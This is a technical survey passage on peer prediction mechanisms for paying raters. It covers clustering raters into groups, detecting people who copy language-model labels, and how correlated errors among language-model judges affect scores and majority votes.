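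Kong's determinant mechanism needs no score matrices. It multiplies two determinants, so the minus signs that arise when two raters' labels are reversed relative to each other cancel on average. In the taste example, with four shared tasks and a payment of 1, 0 or −1, an honest majority rater earns 0.075 on average and an honest minority rater 0.055. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* shows that with four or five yes/no tasks, Kong's average payment is the only one, up to scale, that is zero for unrelated reports and never rewards distortion.

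With more labels, the determinant mechanism pays much less. Lenient Ann and strict Ben would expect to earn about 0.0008 from six shared essays. The extremal grader would expect to earn nothing, however carefully she worked, because she leaves three of the five grades unused, which makes the determinant zero. A learned score matrix could still reward her, for example by counting her A as agreement with an accurate grader's B.

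Agarwal and colleagues examined eight crowdsourcing datasets and found too little overlap between raters to learn the true matrices for individual pairs with reasonable accuracy. Their mechanism sorts raters into groups and learns one matrix for each pair of groups.

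## How far does clustering the raters help?

Agarwal and colleagues first presented their mechanism in 2017 under the name correlated agreement for heterogeneous agents (CAHU). It assumes that a large crowd contains only a few kinds of rater. In one citizen science project they cite, volunteers who classified images of possible supernovae fell into five groups with different habits. With ten groups, the designer needs 55 Delta matrices, one for each pair of groups and one for each group with itself, however many raters there are.

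### One matrix for each pair of groups

CAHU works in three steps:

1. The designer puts two raters in the same group if their labels relate in a similar way to the labels of other raters.
2. For each pair of groups, the designer estimates the average Delta matrix over all pairs of raters with one member in each, and takes the score matrix from its signs.
3. The designer scores each rater against randomly chosen peers as in correlated agreement, using the score matrix for the two raters' groups.

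In a course, the designer could collect a semester of peer grades, sort the students into groups and calculate all the scores at the end.

The journal version, published in 2020, gives an example with two labels and four raters, here called Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan. Ann and Ben are in one group, and Carol and Dan are in the other. The table gives the Delta entry for matching labels, and the entry for different labels is its negative.

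| Pair | The pair's own entry | The groups' average |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Carol and Dan | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ann and Carol | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ben and Dan | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ann and Dan | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Ben and Carol | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Agarwal and colleagues measure the distance between two matrices by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. The clustering error is the largest such distance between a pair of raters' own matrix and the matrix for their groups. Here the matrices differ by at most 0.05 in each of four entries, so the clustering error is 0.2.

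The groups' averages have the right sign for all six pairs, so honest raters lose nothing. Ann earns 0.30 with Ben, 0.30 with Carol and 0.10 with Dan, an average of 0.23. If the designer put all four raters in one group, the average entry for matching labels would be about −0.02. The mechanism would then pay everyone for disagreeing, even Ann and Ben, and Ann's average would fall to 0.03.

### What the guarantee allows

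The designer also makes a learning error, the distance between a pair of groups' true average matrix and the estimate. The main theorem has two parts. First, under any combination of strategies, a rater earns at most what she would if everyone were honest, plus the clustering error and the learning error. Second, a rater who ignores her signal earns strictly less than she would if everyone were honest. Only the second part requires every rater's honest payoff, calculated with the correct score matrices and averaged over her possible peers, to exceed the sum of the two errors.

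The proof starts from the fact that two raters can't earn more than the sum of the positive entries in their own Delta matrix, whatever score matrix the designer uses. Honest raters earn less than this only on entries where the groups' estimate has the wrong sign. On those entries, zero lies between the pair's entry and the estimate, so the loss is no more than the distance between them. Summed over all entries, the loss is at most the two errors combined. A rater who ignores her signal still earns exactly zero, as in correlated agreement.

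In the four-rater example, the honest payoff is 0.23 and the clustering error is 0.2, which leaves only 0.03 for the learning error. Getting the learning error that low takes about 3,600 shared tasks, by the formula for one pair's joint distribution. But if each label is equally common, about 65 would usually be enough to show that Ann and Dan disagree more often than they agree. The theorem requires so many more because it treats every difference between a pair and its groups as a possible loss, although only a wrong sign causes one.

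The condition can also fail because of how other raters behave. If 80% of the crowd guesses, an honest rater who is right 80% of the time averages only 0.036, and the condition holds only if the two errors add up to less than that.

When a sign is wrong, a rater can gain by misreporting. In the earlier essay example, the strict grader could gain this way when the matrix came from lenient graders. He would have the same incentive to misreport if a designer grouped him with the lenient graders.

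### Sorting the raters

The clustering algorithm is greedy, meaning that it places raters one at a time and never moves them afterward. The first rater starts a group. To decide whether Dan belongs with Carol, the designer finds a third rater who has enough tasks in common with both, and compares the third rater's Delta matrix with Dan to her Delta matrix with Carol. If the two matrices are close enough, Dan joins Carol's group. If he isn't close enough to any existing group, he starts a new one.

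In the example, two raters from the same group are always 0.4 apart by this measure, and two from different groups are at least 0.8 apart. A threshold of 0.6 therefore finds the right groups regardless of the order in which the raters arrive. In general, the theorem requires such a gap with respect to every possible third rater, and the number of shared tasks required grows as the gap narrows. In the example, that number is on the order of 400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

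Real crowds may have no clear gap between groups of raters. If raters' accuracies are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, any boundary will separate raters who are almost equally accurate, and the groups will depend on who arrived first.

One careless rater can also make the algorithm fail. If she guesses, her Delta matrix with every other rater is zero, so as a third rater she makes everyone look the same. When tasks come at random from a large pool, Agarwal and colleagues pick two reference raters at random to label the whole pool so that raters can be sorted into groups, and one of the two serves as the third rater in nearly every comparison. If that one guesses, almost everyone ends up in one group. A designer could guard against this by choosing trustworthy reference raters.

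### Two ways to learn the matrices

The direct way is to pick one representative from each group, have the representatives label the same tasks, and use their Delta matrices for the whole groups. This requires no assumption about why the raters' labels are related, but a representative may be atypical of its group. The theorem's bound covers this case but is very loose. In the four-rater example it exceeds 0.8, which is more than any rater earns, even though every choice of representatives would give the right signs.

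The other way uses the Dawid–Skene model. The designer takes three groups at a time and records how often each combination of three labels occurs, using the report of one random member of each group on each task. If the groups' errors are independent given the truth, the resulting three-way table is a sum of simpler tables, one for each possible true answer. Each of these is a product of the three groups' label probabilities for that answer. Tensor decomposition recovers the simpler tables from the total. (With only two groups, many different sets of simpler tables would fit.) This gives each group's average confusion matrix C and the frequency π of each true answer y, and the Delta matrix for groups s and t follows:

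Δ(i, j) = Σ π(y) × C_s(y, i) × C_t(y, j) − P_s(i) × P_t(j).

The sum runs over the possible true answers, and P_s(i) is the overall probability that a member of group s perceives label i. No two raters need to share many tasks, because the members of a group can divide the tasks among themselves.

The next table gives the order of the total number of labels required for N raters, K groups and n labels, when the designer wants to sort the raters with precision γ and learn the matrices with precision e.

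| | Raters label the same tasks | Tasks come at random from a pool of m |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the raters | N × n²/γ² | N × n²/γ² + m |
| Learning matrices directly | K × n²/e² | K × m^(7/8) × n/e |
| Learning through Dawid–Skene | N × n⁷/e² | K × n⁷/e² |

With five grades and a precision of 0.1, n²/e² is 2,500 and n⁷/e² is about 7.8 million. With two labels, they are 400 and 12,800. The table omits a factor that multiplies n⁷/e² and depends on how informative the groups' labels are. I calculate from the theorem that this factor is about 160 million for two groups of raters who are right 80% of the time on an evenly split question.

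Bounds this large prove that a finite number of tasks is enough, but they don't help a designer estimate how many are needed in practice.

Sorting raters into groups also takes many labels. If every rater labels the same 2,500 essays, the designer can estimate every pair's matrix to the same precision and doesn't need groups. Grouping saves work when the tasks are spread across raters. In the earlier crowd of 1,000 raters who each label 100 of 10,000 tasks, two raters share one task on average. If two reference raters label all 10,000, everyone else shares 100 tasks with each of them, and the designer needs only about 20% more labels. Those 100 shared tasks give a sorting precision of about 0.2 with two possible labels, but 0.5 with five grades, which is too coarse to be useful.

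### Conditional independence returns

Like correlated agreement, CAHU doesn't require raters' errors to be independent given the truth if the designer learns the matrices directly. Learning them with Dawid–Skene does require this independence, and can get signs wrong when it fails.

Suppose every post on a forum insults one of three communities, each equally often, and raters flag only the posts that insult their own. Two raters from different communities never flag the same post, so their entry for matching labels is −0.11. Direct learning estimates this entry and pays the two raters for disagreeing, so honest raters earn 0.22. In the Dawid–Skene model for yes/no questions, the sign of a pair's covariance is the product of two factors, one for each group. All three pairs of communities have negative covariance here, but three factors can't all have opposite signs, so the model must get the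 sign wrong for at least one pair.

The tensor method also assumes that each group, on average, gives the correct label more often than any other label, and uses this to match each recovered table to a true answer. The paper's "contrarian" graders break this assumption. With two labels, the algorithm would treat a group that is wrong 80% of the time as one that is right 80% of the time, and would reward it for agreeing with accurate raters. Honest members of that group would lose 0.18 on average whenever they were paired with an accurate rater. The "extremal" graders, who use only two of the five grades, break another of the theorem's conditions, that the table of labels for any two groups must be invertible.

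### The test on eight datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the clustering on eight crowdsourcing datasets, with tasks such as judging the tone of tweets, identifying dog breeds and rating the relevance of search results. Each dataset had 10 to 766 raters and two to four labels. The number of groups ranged from 5% to 15% of the number of raters.

Honest raters lose some payoff when score matrices have the wrong signs for them. This loss is also an upper limit on what a rater could gain by misreporting, if the designer made no learning error. When there were 15% as many groups as raters, the measured loss averaged less than 20% of a rater's expected payoff and less than 5% of the maximum payoff. For a rater who expects 0.18 points per bonus task, 20% would be 0.036 points.

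This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. The datasets came with known answers, which the researchers used to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. A designer who uses peer prediction has no such answers for most tasks. The researchers then clustered the confusion matrices with k-means++, a standard method, instead of the greedy algorithm. They also calculated the pairs' Delta matrices from the confusion matrices, so the results could not reflect any errors that raters shared.

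They did not measure the learning error, because raters in these datasets had too few tasks in common. More data would reduce this error, but the clustering error stays the same unless the designer adds groups.

Setting the number of groups at 15% of the raters also produces many groups. In the largest dataset, it gives about 115, with fewer than seven members each on average. These groups form 6,670 pairs, counting each group's pairing with itself. In theory, the savings are largest when the number of groups stays fixed as the crowd grows, but this test doesn't show that a fixed number would be enough.

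A small average loss can also hide a minority of raters who are badly served. If the signs are right for 95% of raters and wrong for the rest, the average loss will be small, but the other 5% will have good reason to misreport. Three of the eight datasets have only two labels, and in that case one score matrix already suits every pair of raters who beat chance. The whole analysis also assumes that the tasks are alike beforehand.

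### Can raters exploit the groups?

The designer learns the groups from reports, so raters might try to change their group or the score matrices. A second theorem shows that even if raters could choose any score matrices, no strategies would earn them more than honest reporting earns with matrices learned from honest reports, plus the same two errors.

As with separate matrices for each pair, a group can still reverse all its labels without losing anything. Raters who are simply wrong can also earn well. Suppose a question is evenly split and a rater's peer is right 80% of the time. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time earns 0.24 once the designer has learned to reward the pair's disagreements, while an honest rater who is right 80% of the time earns 0.18. The higher payment is reasonable in one sense, since the first rater's labels are 90% accurate when reversed. But the buyer can't tell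 from the reports alone which group to reverse, and needs either some known answers or an assumption, such as that the largest group is right.

CAHU also requires that each rater sees every other rater as equally likely to be their peer. Suppose two raters from the same group learn that nobody else labelled the tasks they share. They can both answer "yes" on those tasks, and on their remaining tasks one can always say "yes" and the other "no". If the penalty tasks come from outside the overlap, the two raters earn 1.00 per bonus task without doing any work. Agarwal and colleagues allow raters to agree on a plan before the designer hands out the tasks, but assume that afterwards raters can't work out who their peers are. They suggest anonymising homework in online courses, which would make peers harder to identify, though students could still compare the essays they received.

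Sorting raters by visible characteristics, such as demographics or reputation, would give them less influence over how they are grouped. Agarwal and colleagues mention this as a way to reduce the amount of data needed. But two people of the same age and from the same region may still grade very differently.

### Groups in models that only combine labels

Statisticians have also grouped raters to estimate the true answers, without paying anyone for agreement. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and colleagues, 2014) estimates the answers, the groups and the confusion matrices together. Most earlier work estimated the answers first and looked for groups afterwards, so the groups could not improve those estimates.

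Their models use a Chinese restaurant process, so the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. Each rater joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with a probability that depends on a separate parameter. In one model, all members of a group share a confusion matrix, while in the other, each member has her own, drawn from the group's distribution.

The researchers compared both with majority vote and with a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene that treats raters separately. All four datasets had two labels.

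| Task | Raters | Majority vote | Separate raters | Shared matrix | Similar matrices | Groups found (shared / similar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two bird species a photograph shows | 39 | 75.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 11.3 / 3.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 7.7 / 2.3 |
| Whether a headline is positive or negative | 38 | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 3.5 / 2.3 |
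| Which of two events came first | 76 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 6.2 / 3.2 |

Grouping made little difference on three of the tasks. It got two more answers right out of 800 on the sentences, and one fewer photograph right out of 108 on the birds. On the headlines, the better model got four more right out of 100. When the researchers deleted labels to imitate the start of a project, grouping helped more on the sentences and the headlines. With few labels per person, the model that treats raters separately did worse than majority vote on the headlines.

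Two or three loose groups were enough here, which in most cases is far less than 15% of the number of raters. But the groups mostly separate careful raters from careless ones. In the bird data, almost half the raters belonged to two groups that tended to give every photograph the same label. A payment mechanism doesn't need to identify raters who always give the same label, because they earn zero anyway.

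With few labels, the models tend to put everyone in one group and behave like majority vote, which is a sensible fallback for estimating answers but could do harm in a payment mechanism. If a designer used those groups to set payments, the mechanism would score a minority with opposite tastes using the majority's matrix, and the minority would gain by reversing its reports, as in the 70/30 example.

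Moreno and colleagues suggest using the groups to reward the best raters and exclude spammers, but they don't consider how raters would respond.

### Mechanisms that need no groups

Agarwal and colleagues ask at the end of their paper whether a designer could handle different raters without clustering, using a similar amount of data. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) replaces the score matrix with a scoring function learned from the reports. The function estimates whether two reports concern the same task or different tasks, and honest raters earn more when its estimates are more accurate. A poorly learned function can only lower their expected pay below the ideal, so raters have no reason to sabotage the learning. Correlated agreement is a special case of this method.

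Their method can also compare a rater with a combination of everyone else's reports instead of a single peer's. The designer then has to learn one scoring function per rater, for how that rater relates to the crowd, instead of one per pair. The combination should also be less noisy than one peer's report. The guarantee is still approximate when the number of tasks is finite, and Kong notes that this limit is inherent in the technique.

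Kong's determinant mechanism needs no groups either, but it can't reward the extremal grader. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* offers a mechanism that can. It scores raters by how much one rater's report improves a prediction of the other's, and it works even if the two have different numbers of labels. Kong showed that no mechanism with a fixed number of tasks can reward the rater with more labels, but that result doesn't apply here because the number of tasks is random. It averages less than three, though a particular pair may need many more.

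Changing the question can also make it unnecessary to group raters. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask raters to rank items and pay them when their pairwise comparisons agree with a peer's. Raters can differ in how noisy their judgments are, much as they can on yes/no questions if they all do better than chance. But each rater must be more likely to put two items in the right order than in the wrong one, so the guarantee doesn't cover communities with opposite tastes.

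### When raters and tasks both differ

CAHU allows raters to differ but requires similar tasks, while the CAH mechanism of Mandal and colleagues allows tasks to differ but requires interchangeable raters. Agarwal and colleagues suggest connecting the two lines of work, but leave this to future research.

If the designer knows the task types, they can simply run CAHU separately for each type. Its theorem then applies within each type, as long as raters can't see finer differences between tasks. But this takes a lot of data. Ten groups and 20 types require 1,100 matrices. With two labels and a precision of 0.1, each group's representative would have to label about 400 tasks of each type, or 8,000 in total. With five grades, the total would be 50,000. The designer might also have to sort the raters again for each type, since someone who is strict about essays may be lenient about computer code.

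Mixing the types avoids this problem but brings back the earlier ones. Raters who report each restaurant type's usual answer would probably form their own group, and CAHU would pay them 0.50 when they were paired with each other. Mixing can also distort the groups if raters choose their own tasks. Suppose two identical raters are right 80% of the time, but one labels only Italian restaurants while the other labels the full mixture. The difference in restaurants alone would put their Delta matrices 0.23 apart when measured against a third rater with the same accuracy.

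For hidden types, the closest existing result is still the yes/no mechanism by Kamble and colleagues, which also allows raters to differ. Frongillo's 2026 work in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* allows different raters too, but only when all tasks come from the same distribution.

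## What happens when raters share errors or sources?

Two raters may make the same mistake because a task is hard or because they share an influence, such as the same training, a common rule of thumb or a language model they both consult. The effect on peer prediction depends on whether this influence is part of what each rater honestly perceives or is something she can report in place of her own judgment.

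### When the bias is part of the judgment

Suppose a company's training convinces its raters that answers citing sources are trustworthy. A rater who reads a false answer with invented citations then sincerely believes it is accurate. This bias is part of her signal, so under the theorem of Shnayder and colleagues, honest reporting still pays the most.

Raters who share a bias will tend to make the same errors. Suppose half of the answers being rated are accurate, each rater is right 70% of the time, and the bias makes any two raters' labels match on 90% of tasks. If their labels are evenly split, they would match 50% of the time by chance, so they score 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A designer who assumed the Dawid–Skene model would infer that each rater was right 95% of the time and that a majority vote of three was right 99% of the time. With raters who are this accurate and match this often, a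 majority vote of three can be right at most 75% of the time.

### When raters can copy instead

Without the common bias, two raters who are each right 70% of the time match on 58% of tasks and earn 0.08. If both instead submit answers from the same language model, and those answers match 90% of the time and are evenly split, they earn 0.40 without judging anything. The designer can't tell their reports from those of the biased raters. The theorem doesn't cover the choice to use a model, because it assumes each rater has only one signal per task.

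The temptation to copy the model depends on what the other raters do. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the raters'. A rater who copies while her peer judges honestly earns 0.04, less than she would earn by judging. But once more than 10% of her peers copy, she earns more by copying, even without counting the effort it saves.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that this problem affects every mechanism that sets payments from the reports alone, without prior information about how signals are distributed. If raters can observe two things about each essay, such as its quality and its number of grammatical mistakes, no such mechanism can guarantee that reporting quality pays best. A mechanism that pays best for reporting quality under one pattern of signals would pay more for counting mistakes if the patterns for quality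 and mistakes were swapped.

The paper recommends comparing some reports with those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, and paying a flat amount for the rest. It proves that, for every applicable mechanism it examines, this takes fewer trusted reports than combining the checks with peer prediction. In the copying example, a rater scored against the correct answer earns 0.20 for judging and 0.10 for copying. If the designer scored the remaining tasks by peer prediction, more than 76% of tasks would have to be checked for honest raters to earn more than copiers. With a flat payment instead, honest raters earn more at any checking rate, though the designer may have to scale up the reward to cover their effort.

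Yin and colleagues use planted AI mistakes as checks. They argue that the planted mistakes can be somewhat easier to correct than natural ones, as long as finding them takes the same careful work. The method fails if raters can recognise the planted tasks before making any effort.

### Scoring what raters add to the model

A designer who suspects copying can also run a language model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to modify correlated agreement:

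1. The designer gets a model's label for each task and groups the tasks by that label.
2. Within each group, the designer estimates the Delta matrix from the raters' reports and takes its signs.
3. The designer scores Ann's report on a shared task against Ben's report on it, then subtracts her score against Ben's report on another task in the same group.

This is the same fix that worked for restaurants, except that tasks are grouped by the model's label instead of by cuisine. If copied answers always match the designer's, copiers give the same answer throughout each group and earn zero. But a model's answers can vary from run to run, and then grouping by the designer's run removes only part of what the copiers share. The table continues the example, assuming that the runs vary at random around one underlying answer.

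| What the raters do | Original score, runs match 90% | Conditioned score, runs match 90% | Conditioned score, runs match 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.08 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| One judges, one copies | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Both copy | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.045 |

Conditioning works better when the model is more consistent. At 90% consistency, it removes four fifths of the copiers' score, but two copiers still earn slightly more than two honest raters. At 95%, honest raters earn clearly more.

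Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which assume that a rater's own judgment and the label she copies are related only through the truth. This assumption fails if people and models share a bias.

The broader guarantee covers every way of combining a judgment with a copied label, such as answering "yes" if either is "yes". It requires the designer's label to account for almost everything the copied labels have in common. A copied label must reveal almost nothing about the truth beyond what the designer's label reveals, and two copied labels must be almost independent given both the truth and the designer's label. Even small departures from these conditions weaken the guarantee considerably. With two possible labels and departures of 0.01, the theorem limits the gain from misreporting only to 0.28, more than three times what honest raters earn in the example.

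The narrower guarantee covers what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a rater reports her judgment on some tasks and copies or guesses on the rest without judging them. It requires only that, given the designer's label, the reports of two honest raters be more closely related than those of two copiers or those of a copier and an honest rater.

The paper also gives an example meant to show that the broader guarantee needs its strong assumptions, but the example doesn't settle this because it falls outside the paper's model. When the leftover dependence between copied labels is 0.1, honest raters score 0.28 and raters who combine both signals score 0.32. However, a rater's judgment in this example depends on her copied label even when the truth is fixed, which the model excludes.

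### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two sets of human labels. In the first, five crowdworkers judged whether each of 3,459 comments on political news was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary raters and two experts compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale.

The researchers ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models three times on each task, so that two runs could stand for copiers and one for the designer's label. The table gives the conditioned scores when all three runs came from the same model, with the copiers' score before the humans'. (The paper's figures are twice as large because they count both the positive and the negative entries of the Delta matrix.)

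| Model | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.016 / 0.096 | 0.063 / 0.104 | 0.081 / 0.084 | 0.113 / 0.133 |
| GPT-4 | 0.014 / 0.083 | 0.046 / 0.076 | 0.052 / 0.099 | 0.128 / 0.113 |
| Gemma | 0.038 / 0.083 | 0.058 / 0.132 | 0.066 / 0.119 | 0.123 / 0.142 |
| Mistral | 0.020 / 0.082 | 0.042 / 0.090 | 0.047 / 0.101 | 0.118 / 0.143 |
| Phi | 0.040 / 0.087 | 0.033 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.109 | 0.124 / 0.142 |

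The strong assumptions usually failed. They require the copiers to score close to zero, and random guessing scores about 0.025 on this scale, according to the paper. The copiers exceeded that in 17 of the 20 cases. The weaker assumption did much better, with humans outscoring copiers in 19 cases. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers would earn more than two people who did the work. With the other models, humans led only slightly on that data.

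### When the designer has the wrong model

Copiers may use different models. When Ann and Ben copied from different models and the designer had only Ann's, two humans outscored them in all 80 combinations tested. The risk is greater when the designer has neither model. On the preference data, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to an expert's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. This was no longer true once the researchers conditioned on another run of GPT-4.

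In the copying example, two copiers earn 0.22 if the designer's model matches the copied answers 80% of the time, and 0.38 if it matches them 60% of the time. Honest raters still earn no more than 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each rater's score once for every model she might have used, and keeping the lowest. This worked well in simulations where copiers chose between two models and the designer had both. It can't protect against copying from a model the designer hasn't thought of. Zhang and colleagues consider copying less serious when every copier uses a different model, because the copied labels then disagree and ordinary methods can flag the copiers as outliers. This is true only if the models disagree often enough.

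They also tested how well the scores identify cheaters by replacing some of the human raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common label. Each kind made up as much as 20% of the raters. On the preference data, a randomly chosen human outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time under the conditioned mechanism and 70% of the time under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulations, these figures were at most 77% and 43%, respectively.

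On the hateful, offensive and toxic labels, conditioning raised the average by only one or two percentage points. When the cheaters used Phi on the preference data, a standard Dawid–Skene estimate of each rater's accuracy outperformed conditioning, 97% to 93%.

The good result with GPT-4 seems to conflict with the table, where two GPT-4 copiers outscored two humans. The results probably differ because copiers made up at most a fifth of the simulated crowd, so their peers were mostly human. The mechanism can identify a minority of copiers even when it couldn't stop everyone from copying.

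Conditioning also becomes more expensive as models improve. If the designer's model is right 95% of the time, two honest raters who are right 70% of the time earn only 0.015 points, because they have little to add. Covering nine cents of effort then requires paying about $5.90 per point, compared with $1.13 without conditioning. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, the method could reward errors that people share.

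### Asking raters for the cheap signal

Kong and Schoenebeck deal with signals that take little effort to observe by asking raters to report them. In their essay example from earlier, two raters would earn the most for the least useful report under plain correlated agreement. They would earn 0.50 for reporting length, because raters never misjudge it, 0.32 for writing and only 0.08 for quality.

One mechanism lets a rater report both her considered grade and the grade she would have given after a quick look. It pays for the information the considered grade adds, giving more weight to information that takes more effort. If the designer knew each essay's length and writing exactly, and compared only essays alike in both, quality judgments would earn about 0.05 and low-effort reports would earn nothing.

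The method assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but an expert knows the answer is Maine. If her payment depended on agreement, she would be tempted to say Florida. Under their mechanism, she can report "Maine" and also predict that less informed people will say "Florida".

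Language models don't fit this hierarchy well. Someone who has read an essay carefully can guess how a hurried reader would grade it, but she may have no idea how a model would grade it, and the model's label may reflect things she missed. The designer can get that label directly, so there is no need to ask her for it. Kong and Schoenebeck's approach is more useful for cues the designer can't easily reproduce, such as what the raters know about a student's reputation.

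### How often do language models make the same error?

When language models are the raters, rating takes little effort, so they have less reason to copy. The errors they share are then part of their signals, as they were for the raters who trusted citations.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

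Later studies find the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a legal benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two Claude models chose the same wrong option about 70% of the time, although this figure is based on only 14 or 15 questions per pair.

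Other studies convert the average correlation ρ between models' errors into a number of independent votes. For k models, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for online shopping, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates.

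| Study | Raters | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same 9 models comparing responses | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
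| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Choosing models from different companies does not always make their errors much less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models made more difference, since the errors of frontier models and small open models correlated at only 0.07.

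Difficulty doesn't explain most of this in Kohli's data. Allowing for how much people disagreed about each item explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using the Dawid–Skene model didn't help either. Its answers were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

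An average correlation can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would miss 2.3%.

Part of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make every good model appear wrong on the same items. Suppose 4% of the reference labels were wrong and two models made independent errors on another 4%. Their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 for the three frontier judges. Such mistakes can't explain all of the correlation, because the shared errors hardly changed when the study of numerical estimates removed suspect answers.

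People seem to share fewer errors than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between four and six independent votes. But he drew those labels at random from all the votes on each item, so his estimate leaves out any errors that particular people share.

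### Scoring language models against each other

A mechanism that compares models with each other rewards the errors they share. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, two such judges match about 84% of the time and score 0.34, compared with 0.09 if their errors were independent. A designer who assumed independence would conclude from the score of 0.34 that the judges were right 91% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge.

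The scores would also rank judges badly. A fourth judge that was right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the others', would score only 0.13 against them. If the designer used these scores to choose or train judges, they would favor the less accurate ones. Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when one model grades others against its own answers. The grading model overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks the errors they share with it as correct, and understates the accuracy of stronger ones.

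The assumptions behind existing schemes allow raters to share errors or sources. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* requires the models' signals to be sufficiently correlated, and shared errors make that condition easier to meet. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* rewards an answer for helping a third model predict another model's answer. A common misconception can help as much as the truth, so the scheme needs a sufficiently varied pool of models.

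Shared errors also affect the conditioned mechanism when people are the raters. Suppose two people copy two of the frontier judges, while the designer uses the third, and each pair of judges matches 84% of the time. The copiers' score falls from 0.34 to about 0.11, which is still higher than the score of about 0.07 that two people would get if they did the work and were right 70% of the time, with independent errors.

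## Can the assumptions be tested without the true answers?

Shared errors and uneven difficulty both break the assumption that raters err independently given the true answer. A designer who has only the reports can't see the errors, but can check whether the Dawid–Skene model can reproduce the reports. This check works only if the reports supply more numbers than the model has unknowns.

### Counting frequencies and unknowns

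Three raters who answer a yes/no question can produce eight patterns of answers. The eight frequencies add up to one, so only seven can vary independently. The model also has seven unknowns. One is how often the truth is "yes", and the other six are each rater's probabilities of saying "yes" when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". Some choice of these unknowns will usually fit the frequencies exactly, so the fit can't test the model's assumptions.

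| Raters | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives the number left over for J raters as 2^J − 2J − 2.

A perfect fit with three raters can be badly wrong. Write a, b and c for the factors of Ann, Ben and Carol in the earlier covariance formula, and π for the share of tasks where the truth is "yes". Then Cov(A, B) = π(1 − π)ab, and so

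Cov(A, B) × Cov(A, C) / Cov(B, C) = π(1 − π)a².

Suppose all three raters are right 80% of the time on an evenly split question, but Ann and Ben share the misleading feature from earlier, which fools them both on one task in ten. The covariance between Ann and Ben is then 0.161, and each has a covariance of 0.09 with Carol. The formula gives estimated accuracies of 90% for Ann and Ben and 72% for Carol. These estimates are wrong, but they reproduce all seven frequencies. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas of this kind for three medical tests. They concluded that the estimates have no basis when independence fails, and cautioned against using the method in practice.

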